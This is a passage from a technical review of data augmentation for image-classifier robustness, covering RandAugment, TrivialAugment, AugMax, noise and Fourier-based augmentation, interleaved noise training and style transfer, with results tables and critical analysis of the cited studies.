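RandAugment has so few settings that researchers can tune it on the full task instead of a small substitute. This matters because the best distortion strength rises with the size of the network and of the training set. On CIFAR-100, a narrow Wide-ResNet did best with $N=1$ and $M=2$, while one five times as wide did best with $N=2$ and $M=14$ (the scale for $M$ was extended beyond 10). AutoAugment searches with a small network and a few thousand images, so it can choose distortions that are too weak for the final model.

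*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removes the search. It applies one random operation to each image, at a random strength between 0 and 30, and has nothing to tune. The table shows the paper's comparison, with accuracy converted to error. Search compute is in multiples of one ordinary training run.

| Method | Possible settings | Search cost | CIFAR-100 error (%) | ImageNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
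| AutoAugment | about $10^{32}$ | 40–800 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| RandAugment | about $10^2$ | 4–80 | 16.7 | 22.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 0 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

### Do learned policies beat random ones?

In the original AutoAugment experiments, the searched policy did better than random ones. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet had 2.6% error with the learned policy, compared with an average of 3.1% for policies with random operations, probabilities and magnitudes. The random policies seem to have added nothing, because the same network also had 3.1% error with Cutout alone, and the AutoAugment training included Cutout. Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless considered even the random policies an appreciable improvement.

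A random AutoAugment policy is drawn once and kept for the whole training run, so a poor choice of operation or strength affects all of it. RandAugment and TrivialAugment instead draw at random from the full list of operations for every image, which gives more variety and means a single bad draw has little effect.

Learning can still help a little. In the RandAugment experiments, learning the probabilities of the 14 operations reduced CIFAR-10 error from 4.2% to 3.9% on a small network and from 2.7% to 2.6% on a larger one. But searching for the best strength may not be worth the extra training. Müller and Hutter tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's two numbers on CIFAR-10, which took 91 training runs including the final one. The best setting had 3.58% error, compared with 3.38% for TrivialAugment after a single run.

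TrivialAugment's advantage over AutoAugment comes from its wider ranges of augmentation strength as well as its sampling rule. When Müller and Hutter retrained the CIFAR-100 network with each method, error was 17.1% with AutoAugment and 15.7% with TrivialAugment, which rotated images by up to 135 degrees. With RandAugment's narrower ranges, TrivialAugment's error was 16.5%, so the wider ranges account for more than half of the difference. Random policies also work well partly because people have already chosen a suitable list of operations. Adding blurring, smoothing and two kinds of flip to AutoAugment's list raised TrivialAugment's error on house numbers from 2.0% to 2.4%.

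These comparisons all use in-distribution test images. They show that good accuracy on such images doesn't require a compute-intensive search, but they don't show which policy is best under shift.

### Results on corruptions and new photographs

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) tested AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C after removing the operations that also appear in the test. The policy improved accuracy over ordinary training on all but one corruption. It also did better than training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples on most blurs and all the weather effects. Varied training therefore brought some robustness, even though the policy search did not optimize for it.

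*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) is less favourable. Citing Taori and colleagues, it warns that AutoAugment and RandAugment may not generalise to larger shifts and do poorly on blur and speckle noise. Taori and colleagues studied ImageNet classifiers, so the different datasets may explain part of the disagreement. The two findings are also compatible, since a policy can improve on ordinary training and still leave a high error rate. ImageNet-C-bar, introduced in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), is a stricter test of AutoAugment because its distortions, such as checkerboards, sparkles and plasma noise, look little like the policy's operations.

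CIFAR-10.1 is a mild natural shift. It is a test set of about 2,000 new photographs collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure, but models make more errors on it. Cubuk and colleagues report that their best AutoAugment model had 4.4% error on this set, while the same type of network without AutoAugment had 7.7%. Compared with the original test set, error rose by 2.9 points with AutoAugment and 4.6 points without it.

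AutoAugment's smaller increase in error is weak evidence of robustness. The AutoAugment model began with 1.5% error on the original test set and the other model with about 3.1%, and error rose by a factor of 2.9 with AutoAugment and 2.5 without it. AutoAugment clearly produced a better classifier for the new photographs, but its advantage may come entirely from higher overall accuracy. It would then have positive relative robustness and little or no effective robustness.

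### AugMax

AutoAugment chooses its policy before the final training run. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, instead make a choice for every image during training, by looking for the blend that the current model finds hardest. Like AugMix, AugMax blends a photograph with three randomly altered versions of it. AugMix draws the weight of the original, $m$, and those of the altered versions, $w$, at random, whereas AugMax chooses the weights that most increase the loss:

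$$(m^*,w^*)=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\ \mathcal L\big(f(x_{\text{mix}}(m,w)),\,y\big)$$

If the model classifies the rotated version correctly but misclassifies the solarised one, the solarised version gets more weight. The program finds the weights in five or ten small steps along the gradient of the loss. It then trains the model on both the original image and the hard blend, with a consistency loss.

Wang and colleagues found that these blends varied so much that AugMax alone improved only slightly on AugMix, so they added a new normalisation layer. It rescales some of the network's signals separately for each image, and rescales the rest separately for original and augmented images. Together, AugMax and this layer cut error on CIFAR-100-C from 34.6% to 31.1% on their largest network. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet-C, where mean corruption error fell from 83.1 to 82.6 and error on ordinary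 images rose from 31.9% to 32.4%.

Part of the improvement comes from the new layer. On a Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100-C error was 35.4% with AugMix, 35.0% with AugMix and the layer, and 33.7% with AugMax and the layer, so choosing hard blends accounts for about 1.3 points of the improvement. An ImageNet epoch with AugMax took 5,264 seconds, 45% longer than with AugMix and about twice as long as with ordinary training.

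Making the training images as hard as possible does not work. When Wang and colleagues chose both the blending weights and the strengths of the operations to raise the loss, CIFAR-100-C error was 61.4%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary training. AugMax probably avoids this because its operations stay random and the search changes only their proportions in the blend.

AugMix halved error on corrupted images and improved accuracy on the original test set, but on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 it had the same 11.1% error as ordinary training. AugMax had 9.4% error on CIFAR-10.1. This gain is larger than its small improvement on the original test set would suggest, but it amounts to only about 35 more photographs classified correctly.

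### Vein recognition

*AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods on a very different task, identifying people from infrared images of the veins in their palms or fingers. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on three of the five datasets, one of palms (VERA220) and two of fingers. The corrupted images have mild versions of 19 distortions.

| Training method | VERA220 (%) | VERA220, corrupted (%) | FV-USM (%) | SDUMLA-HMT (%) |
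|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 71.5 | 69.6 | 38.5 | 84.5 |
| Flip | 67.6 | 63.5 | 36.5 | 79.1 |
| Rotation | 63.3 | 62.8 | 34.5 | 91.2 |
| Translation | 64.0 | 60.7 | 31.4 | 90.2 |
| AutoAugment | 80.8 | 75.4 | 88.5 | 79.1 |
| RandAugment | 74.9 | 69.4 | 93.9 | 89.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.4 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| Mixup | 95.3 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 79.9 |

Among methods that alter one image at a time, TrivialAugment did best on corrupted palm images, although on several other networks it came close behind a different method. Mixup did better than TrivialAugment on palms.

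Flips, rotations and translations often did worse than no augmentation. Li and colleagues suggest that these operations misalign the veins or push part of the pattern out of the frame. On SDUMLA-HMT, however, translation helped all seven networks and rotation helped five, probably because people in that dataset placed their fingers at varying positions and angles. These results contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that geometric changes reduce accuracy on every dataset. TrivialAugment's standard list also includes rotation, shearing and translation, so these operations seem less harmful when they affect only some of the images, at varying strengths.

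FV-USM is the closest to a natural shift because its images come from two recording sessions, and Li and colleagues use it to test whether recognition stays accurate over time. RandAugment was the best of the three policies on all five networks and raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 38.5% to 93.9%. Much of this gain may come from reduced overfitting, because the dataset has only 1,476 images and the model was very weak without augmentation.

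On SDUMLA-HMT, AutoAugment reduced accuracy for ResNet-18 but raised it for the other six networks. Across the benchmark, the random policies usually beat AutoAugment's learned policy. But that policy was probably learned from photographs, so the results are weak evidence of what a new search on vein images would achieve.

### What should a search optimise?

A search for robust augmentation policies needs a reward that approximates performance under unknown conditions, and existing methods use different ones. Fast AutoAugment favours transformations that leave images recognisable to a model trained on unaltered ones, which helps keep labels correct but gives little reward for unfamiliar images. Adversarial AutoAugment instead rewards policies that lower training accuracy. In Müller and Hutter's experiments, TrivialAugment matched Adversarial AutoAugment on ordinary CIFAR images when given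 the same amount of computation. *AugMax* shows the danger of rewarding lower accuracy, since a search with too much freedom can produce images from which the model learns very little.

If the training data covers several domains, accuracy on a domain left out of training may be a better reward for the policy search. A hospital network could train a model on data from three hospitals and choose the augmentation policy that gives the highest accuracy at a fourth. This estimates the model's accuracy at a new hospital, provided that the new hospital differs in similar ways.

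Such a search can easily select a setting that was lucky rather than better. On Camelyon17, the random seed alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If all 90 RandAugment settings were equally good and this variation followed a bell curve, the luckiest setting would still score about 16 points above the average. Averaging ten runs per setting would cut this gap to about five points but would take 900 training runs. When there are only a few domains to test on, it is safer to compare a handful of policies, including TrivialAugment, after removing any operation that would make the labels wrong.

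## How do noise and frequency augmentation change what a model relies on?

Training an image classifier on noisy images makes it rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas of light and colour. This helps with noise and some kinds of blur, but it can reduce accuracy in fog or at low contrast, which alter those broad areas. Keeping clean images in the training data seems to avoid most of that loss. Frequency augmentation changes an image only at chosen scales of detail.

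### Why early noise experiments disagreed

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained 50-layer networks from scratch on one distortion each, using ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday categories. The networks beat human viewers on the distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, as did a network trained on uniform noise and tested on salt-and-pepper noise. Training on eight distortions at once raised accuracy on a noise type left out of training only to 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

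Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported nearly the opposite. They continued training an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, but accuracy also rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the 12 corruptions that are not noise. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 27% to 38%, and on pixelation from 45% to 55%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.2 points.

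Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the much heavier noise in the earlier study, which replaced up to 95% of pixels with salt-and-pepper noise and added uniform noise to grey images with contrast reduced to 30%. A network trained only on such images may learn a solution that works only for that noise. The 2020 network was first trained on clean photographs, which remained in its training data alongside the noisy ones. Training from scratch gave worse results, which suggests that the initial training on clean photographs matters too.

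Two other comparisons support this explanation. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception network from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image, which raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network with noise of one strength on half the images, which raised accuracy from 41.6% to 49.5%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* repeated the leave-one-out test with the milder distortions of CIFAR-10-C. Training on the other corruptions, which included two kinds of noise, raised accuracy on the left-out impulse noise from 54.3% to 90.2%.

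The strength of the noise needs tuning. Rusak and colleagues also tried a mixture of the five strengths used for Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The mixture did better than a single strength of 0.5 on the noise corruptions, but its accuracy on the other corruptions was 45.2%, compared with 47.1% for the single strength.

### Patch Gaussian and learned noise

Adding noise to the whole image during training can reduce accuracy on clean images. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* that it lowered a Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 94.1%. Their alternative, Patch Gaussian, adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. With a very large square, it becomes ordinary noise augmentation, and with very strong noise, it resembles Cutout because nothing inside the square remains recognisable.

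Patch Gaussian raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 96.6% and cut mean corruption error by 20% relative to ordinary training. On the corruptions other than noise, it cut the error by 14%, while adding noise to the whole image brought almost no improvement. The results on ImageNet were weaker. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%, and its mean corruption error fell from 75.3 to 71.4. Rusak and colleagues reached a mean corruption error of 64 with noise over whole images, so patches aren't the only way to limit the damage to clean accuracy. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose Patch Gaussian's patch size and noise strength by testing on Gaussian noise, which is in ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C-bar is a stricter test.

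Rusak and colleagues went further and let a second network learn the most harmful noise. This generator, with parameters $\phi$, produces noise $\delta$ that raises the loss, while the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, learns to lower it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The generator draws the noise for each pixel independently and can't adapt it to the photograph. The noise has a fixed overall size, so the generator can't make it stronger. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier stays robust to those too. The training program also replaces the generator with a fresh one at regular intervals, in case the old one is stuck producing a weak kind of noise.

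The resulting classifier withstood much more noise. The median amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake was 39 units for an ordinary ResNet-50, 75 after Gaussian training and 137 after training with the generator. But its accuracy on the 12 other corruptions was only 47.7%, compared with 47.1% after Gaussian training and 50.4% after AugMix, so most of the extra robustness was to noise. A variant that let neighbouring pixels share a pattern raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, probably because the learned specks looked somewhat like snowflakes.

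### What noise adds to the loss

A Taylor expansion gives a more exact account of how noise changes training. Let $\mathcal L(x)$ be the loss on an image $x$. Its gradient $g$ holds the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and its Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast those slopes change. For a small change $\delta$ in the image,

$$\mathcal L(x+\delta)\approx \mathcal L(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

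Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The term $g^\top\delta$ therefore averages to zero. The last term is a sum of products $H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$. Those for two different pixels also average to zero, and those for a single pixel average to $\sigma^2H_{ii}$. This leaves

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(x+\delta)\big]\approx \mathcal L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H)$$

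where the trace, $\text{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries $H_{ii}$. For an image with two pixels, diagonal entries of 3 and 1, and $\sigma=0.1$, the noise adds $0.5\times0.01\times4=0.02$ to the loss. Training can reduce this amount by finding a model whose loss curves less around each image.

In many image classifiers this curvature is a measure of how sensitive the model is. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so close to almost any image its class scores $z_k$ are linear functions of the pixels. With the usual cross-entropy loss and predicted probabilities $p$, the trace is then

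$$\text{tr}(H)=\sum_i \text{Var}_{k\sim p}\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

This term is never negative, and it is large when changing a pixel moves the scores of competing classes by different amounts. The derivatives in the formula make up the network's Jacobian, so Gaussian noise works as a penalty on the Jacobian.

Impulse noise, another name for salt-and-pepper noise, gives a different result. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, replace each pixel with probability $q$ by 0 or 1, both equally likely. The average change in a pixel of value $x_i$ is $q(\tfrac12-x_i)$, and its average square is $q(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2)$. Leaving out products of different pixels, the expected loss is

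$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(x+\delta)\big]\approx \mathcal L(x)+q\sum_i\big(\tfrac12-x_i\big)g_i+\frac q2\sum_i\big(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2\big)H_{ii}$$

Wiemann and colleagues call the first-order term, which contains $g_i$, a Jacobian regulariser, meaning that it pushes the model towards smaller gradients. They argue this because the term cannot exceed the size of the gradient multiplied by the image's distance from mid-grey. But this is only an upper bound, and the term can be negative. For example, if a pixel has value 0.9 and $q=0.1$, its slope is multiplied by $-0.04$, so a slope of 2 lowers the expected loss by 0.08 and a slope of 5 lowers it by 0.2. The term raises the expected loss for steep slopes of one sign and lowers it for those of the other, so it doesn't generally make gradients smaller.

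Training with impulse noise is better understood as training for low contrast. The average value of a pixel under this noise is $(1-q)x_i+q/2$, so the average image is the original photograph faded towards grey. The first-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss is approximately the change in loss from that fading. Impulse noise can still penalise the Jacobian through the second-order term, which gives black and white pixels twice the weight of mid-grey ones.

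The expansion is only a rough guide to training with strong noise. A standard deviation of 0.5 is not small, and clipping noisy pixels to the valid range gives Gaussian noise a first-order effect as well. Even when impulse noise is rare, it can change a pixel from black to white, so a small $q$ does not justify dropping the higher-order terms. The omitted products of different pixels grow with $q^2$, and Wiemann and colleagues use values of $q$ up to 0.65.

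### Fourier heat maps

The expansion treats all pixels alike, but it matters at what scale a corruption changes the image. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves are broad and form the shading and large shapes, while high-frequency waves are narrow and form texture, grain and sharp edges. *A Fourier Perspective* measures a model's sensitivity to each frequency with a Fourier heat map:

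1. Make a wave pattern with one frequency and direction, at a fixed overall strength.
2. Add it to every test image or subtract it, choosing at random, and treat each colour channel separately.
3. Record the model's error rate as the colour of one cell in a grid, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies and directions.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model made many errors when the test images contained noise at any but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest ones. Adversarial training, which uses the small distortions that most raise the model's loss, had the same effect. On images with only the lowest-frequency noise, the ordinary model had less than half the error rate of the other two.

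The pattern also appears in the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C:

| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
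| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

Training on Gaussian noise can make a model more vulnerable to fog and low contrast, probably because the model comes to rely on low frequencies, which are mostly what those corruptions disturb. Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. The noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and the model learns not to rely on it. Ordinary models use that detail heavily, and in one experiment a network identified over half of ImageNet's test images from high frequencies that people can barely see.

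The size of this trade-off depends on the training recipe. On ImageNet, *A Fourier Perspective* added noise to every training image, and accuracy fell from 57% to 47% in fog and from 44% to 36% at low contrast. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, and accuracy fell by only two points in fog and not at all at low contrast. Their network was also pretrained, which may explain part of the difference. Adversarial training reduced accuracy far more in their tests, where one such ResNet-50 had 5.8% accuracy in fog, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary one.

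Frequency does not fully explain robustness. *A Fourier Perspective* also trained a model on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as the fog corruption at each frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The paper suggests that a model needs low frequencies because they hold most of the content of a photograph. Another reason may be that the noise copied the strength of fog's waves but not the way they line up to form smooth banks of haze.

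Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Suppress and Diversify* that several explanations of robustness based on a model's biases did not hold up in large-scale evaluations. They also measured how much a network's internal features change when an image is corrupted. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable features shrank from the early to the late layers under both Gaussian noise and fog, even though these corruptions affect opposite ends of the frequency range.

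### Amplitude and phase

A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its amplitude $A$, which is the wave's strength, and its phase $\varphi$, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Shifting a photograph sideways, with wraparound at the edges, changes only its phases. The phases hold most of the information about where outlines are, while the amplitudes hold more of the information about texture, contrast and overall appearance.

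Some augmentations therefore alter the amplitudes and leave the phases alone. A common form mixes the amplitudes of image $i$ with those of a second image $j$:

$$\tilde x=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big[\big((1-\lambda)A_i+\lambda A_j\big)\,e^{\mathrm i\varphi_i}\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $\lambda$ sets the share of the second image, and $\mathrm i$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit. The mixing is meant to make the model depend on phase. For example, a photograph of a dog mixed with one of a beach takes on some of the beach's texture and contrast but keeps the dog's outline and label.

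This works less well if the test condition changes the phases too, as blur can. *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation* (2023) therefore adds a limited amount of phase variation. It estimates how much information each phase carries that stays valid across domains, and calls the most informative phases vital. The model should then still depend on phase but tolerate some disturbance. Wiemann and colleagues found little benefit in their own tests of the method, VIPAug. A Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-100-C was 52.4% with VIPAug and 52.6% with ordinary training, while a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The ResNet-50 also did worse on ordinary photographs, so the settings used for it may have been poor.

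Another approach is to add waves directly. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, give each colour channel its own wave, with a value at pixel $(u,v)$ of

$$A_{f,\omega}(u,v)=R\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f(u\cos\omega+v\sin\omega-\pi/4)\big)$$

The method draws the frequency $f$ and the direction $\omega$ uniformly at random, and $R$ scales every wave to the same overall size. The method then multiplies the wave by a random strength drawn from an exponential distribution, so faint waves are more common than strong ones. Gaussian noise spreads its strength over all frequencies, whereas this method concentrates it in a single frequency in each channel.

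The striped images look unnatural, so Vaish and colleagues normalise them separately inside the network, as AugMax does with its augmented images. They train on the mean of two losses, one for the striped images and one for images with ordinary augmentation. By their count, this takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, compared with eight times for AugMax. On ImageNet, the method combined with AugMix was 1.6 points more accurate than AugMax on ordinary images and 4.1 points more accurate on corrupted ones. A better heat map would be weak evidence for this method, because a heat map tests the model on the same kind of waves used in training.

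### Interleaved noise

A model that needs both noisy and clean images can be trained on them in separate epochs, or passes through the training data. Wiemann and colleagues run five clean epochs before each noisy one, in which every image gets Gaussian or impulse noise. Gradients can grow sharply when the noise starts, so they rescale each noisy update to 0.4 times the typical size of the last clean updates. The method adds almost no computation.

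They trained a Wide ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs. On ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives error rates averaged over five runs:

| Model and base training | Test set | No added noise (%) | Gaussian (%) | Impulse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100-C | 52.6 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
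| Wide ResNet, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C | 36.9 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | ImageNet-C | 83.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| ViT | ImageNet-C | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| ViT, AugMix | ImageNet-C | 62.4 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 63.2 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | ImageNet-R | 55.3 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| ViT | ImageNet-R | 55.9 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
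| ViT, AugMix | ImageNet-R | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.3 |

Interleaved Gaussian noise produced the clearest gains on CIFAR-100-C, where it reduced error by 5.1 points, or 3.9 excluding the noise corruptions from the test. It also reduced error on clean images from 25.7% to 24.9%. When noise was added to AugMix, the gain shrank to 1.6 points, or 0.7 excluding the noise corruptions, so the two methods overlap considerably. The renditions in ImageNet-R show the same pattern, with gains of about one to two points for noise alone and at most 0.7 when added to AugMix.

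The ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-C are hard to trust. The baseline has 89.1% error, while Rusak and colleagues measured 60.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 2026 model misclassifies 82.6% of the images at the mildest severity, although its error on clean photographs is a normal 25.8%. A fault in how the test images were prepared could produce such a gap. Gains of one or two points on that baseline are therefore weak evidence of how much a properly tested model would improve.

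Wiemann and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks benefit more from impulse noise and transformers more from Gaussian noise. They argue that impulse noise stops convolutional networks from depending on single pixels, while Gaussian noise makes transformers rely more on local detail. Their results only partly support the conclusion, because the Wide ResNet is convolutional but Gaussian noise helped it more on corrupted images, whether or not the noise corruptions are counted. The supporting results come from one ResNet-50 and one ViT, so the preference could be due to the particular models or the noise strengths.

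Training on noisy images can reduce a model's error on corrupted images but increase its error on clean ones. When the Wide ResNet alternated one clean epoch with one Gaussian epoch, its error on corrupted images fell to 42.3%, but its error on clean images rose to 28.3%. With noise in every epoch, clean error was 43.4%, and error on corrupted images went back up to 50.7%. Alternating also worked better than switching between clean and noisy data only once or gradually reducing the noise. The comparison did not include batches that are half clean and half noisy, which Rusak and colleagues used, so the benefit may come from training on both kinds of image throughout, whether or not they alternate by epoch.

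## What does changing an image's style teach a model?

Style transfer gives a photograph the colours and textures of another picture but keeps the original outlines, so the label usually still applies. Training on these altered photographs makes image classifiers more accurate on images with many kinds of corruption. The researchers who first showed this thought it was because the classifiers relied more on shape, but later experiments suggest that the variety of appearances matters more.

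### Adaptive instance normalisation

Early style transfer adjusted each output image in many small steps, which could take minutes. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) introduced a method that needed only one pass through a network. It was nearly a thousand times faster, which made it practical to restyle a whole training set.

The method first passes the photograph and the style image through the early layers of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. These layers produce many channels, each of which records how strongly one feature, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, appears at each position. If $x$ is a channel from the photograph and $y$ is the same channel from the style image, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) gives $x$ the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $y$:

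$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

A second network, the decoder, then turns the altered channels back into an image.

Suppose a brushstroke channel has the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 at four positions in a photograph, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. In a painting full of such strokes, the channel has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. Normalising the photograph's values gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, and rescaling them gives 5, 5, 11 and 11. The channel now has the same mean and standard deviation as in the painting, but it is still strongest at the same positions, which preserves the photograph's layout. A strength setting $\alpha$ blends the new values with the old ones. At $\alpha=0.5$, the blended values are 3, 3, 8 and 8.

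### Stylized-ImageNet

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer to make images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks learn textures because textures are enough to classify ImageNet. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. They made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph once, at full strength, in the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434. Texture no longer predicts the class in these images, so a network has to use larger shapes. When trained and tested on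 them, the patch network had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a full ResNet-50. After this training, the ResNet-50 classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

The table shows how the choice of training images affected a ResNet-50:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2 | 77.3 |
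| Original and stylised | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Original and stylised, then fine-tuning on original | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Training on stylised images alone did not improve the overall corruption score. It helped with noise and low contrast but hurt on three of the four blurs, perhaps because paintings contain much fine detail and the network relied on sharp edges. Training on both stylised and original images reduced error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Fine-tuning on the originals then restored accuracy on ordinary photographs but lost more than half of the robustness gain.

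### Did reliance on shape cause the gain?

Geirhos and colleagues explained the gain by noting that noise, rain and snow distort textures more easily than shapes. But stylised training also shows a network many more colours and textures, which could improve robustness by itself. To separate these explanations, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture (*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, 2021). They used 20 ImageNet classes and included ordinary photographs in the later part of every training run. The shape column gives the number of shape-based answers on 100 images with conflicting cues.

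| Additional training images | Shape answers | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps made the network rely more on shape than training on stylised photographs did, but accuracy on corrupted images fell. It fell on all five networks tested, though by only half a point on one. The most robust network in the table gave fewer shape-based answers than any other network trained on stylised images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles cause the robustness gain and that reliance on shape is a by-product.

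The experiment shows that relying on shape is not enough to make a network robust. It doesn't rule out that some kinds of shape information help, since noise and blur can also damage the thin outlines in an edge map. In another test, Mummadi and colleagues used blurred images to retrain only the parameters that rescale and shift an ordinary network's channels. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Ordinary networks therefore seem to already compute features that survive blur, but give them too little weight.

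Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also revise the claim that networks prefer texture. They point out that the images with conflicting cues had texture across the background as well as on the object, and that this texture often included pieces of outline. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the image was cut into a 6 by 6 grid and the pieces were shuffled. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. However, the two tests aren't equally severe, because by their measures the filter left about half the texture while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing people with networks on the same shuffled images avoids this problem, and people kept 76% of their accuracy.

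A stronger preference for shape doesn't reliably make a classifier better either. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. Models that preferred shape tended to be less accurate on in-distribution images, and the preference did not explain how well models generalised overall. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) similarly finds that models with higher in-distribution accuracy use both shape and texture more.

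### Which styles help?

If variety is what helps, a large collection of styles should work better than a small one, even if the styles look nothing like the test images. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to label every pixel of street scenes from a video game, then evaluating them on three datasets of real streets. Models were scored by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the total area the two regions cover, then averages over classes.

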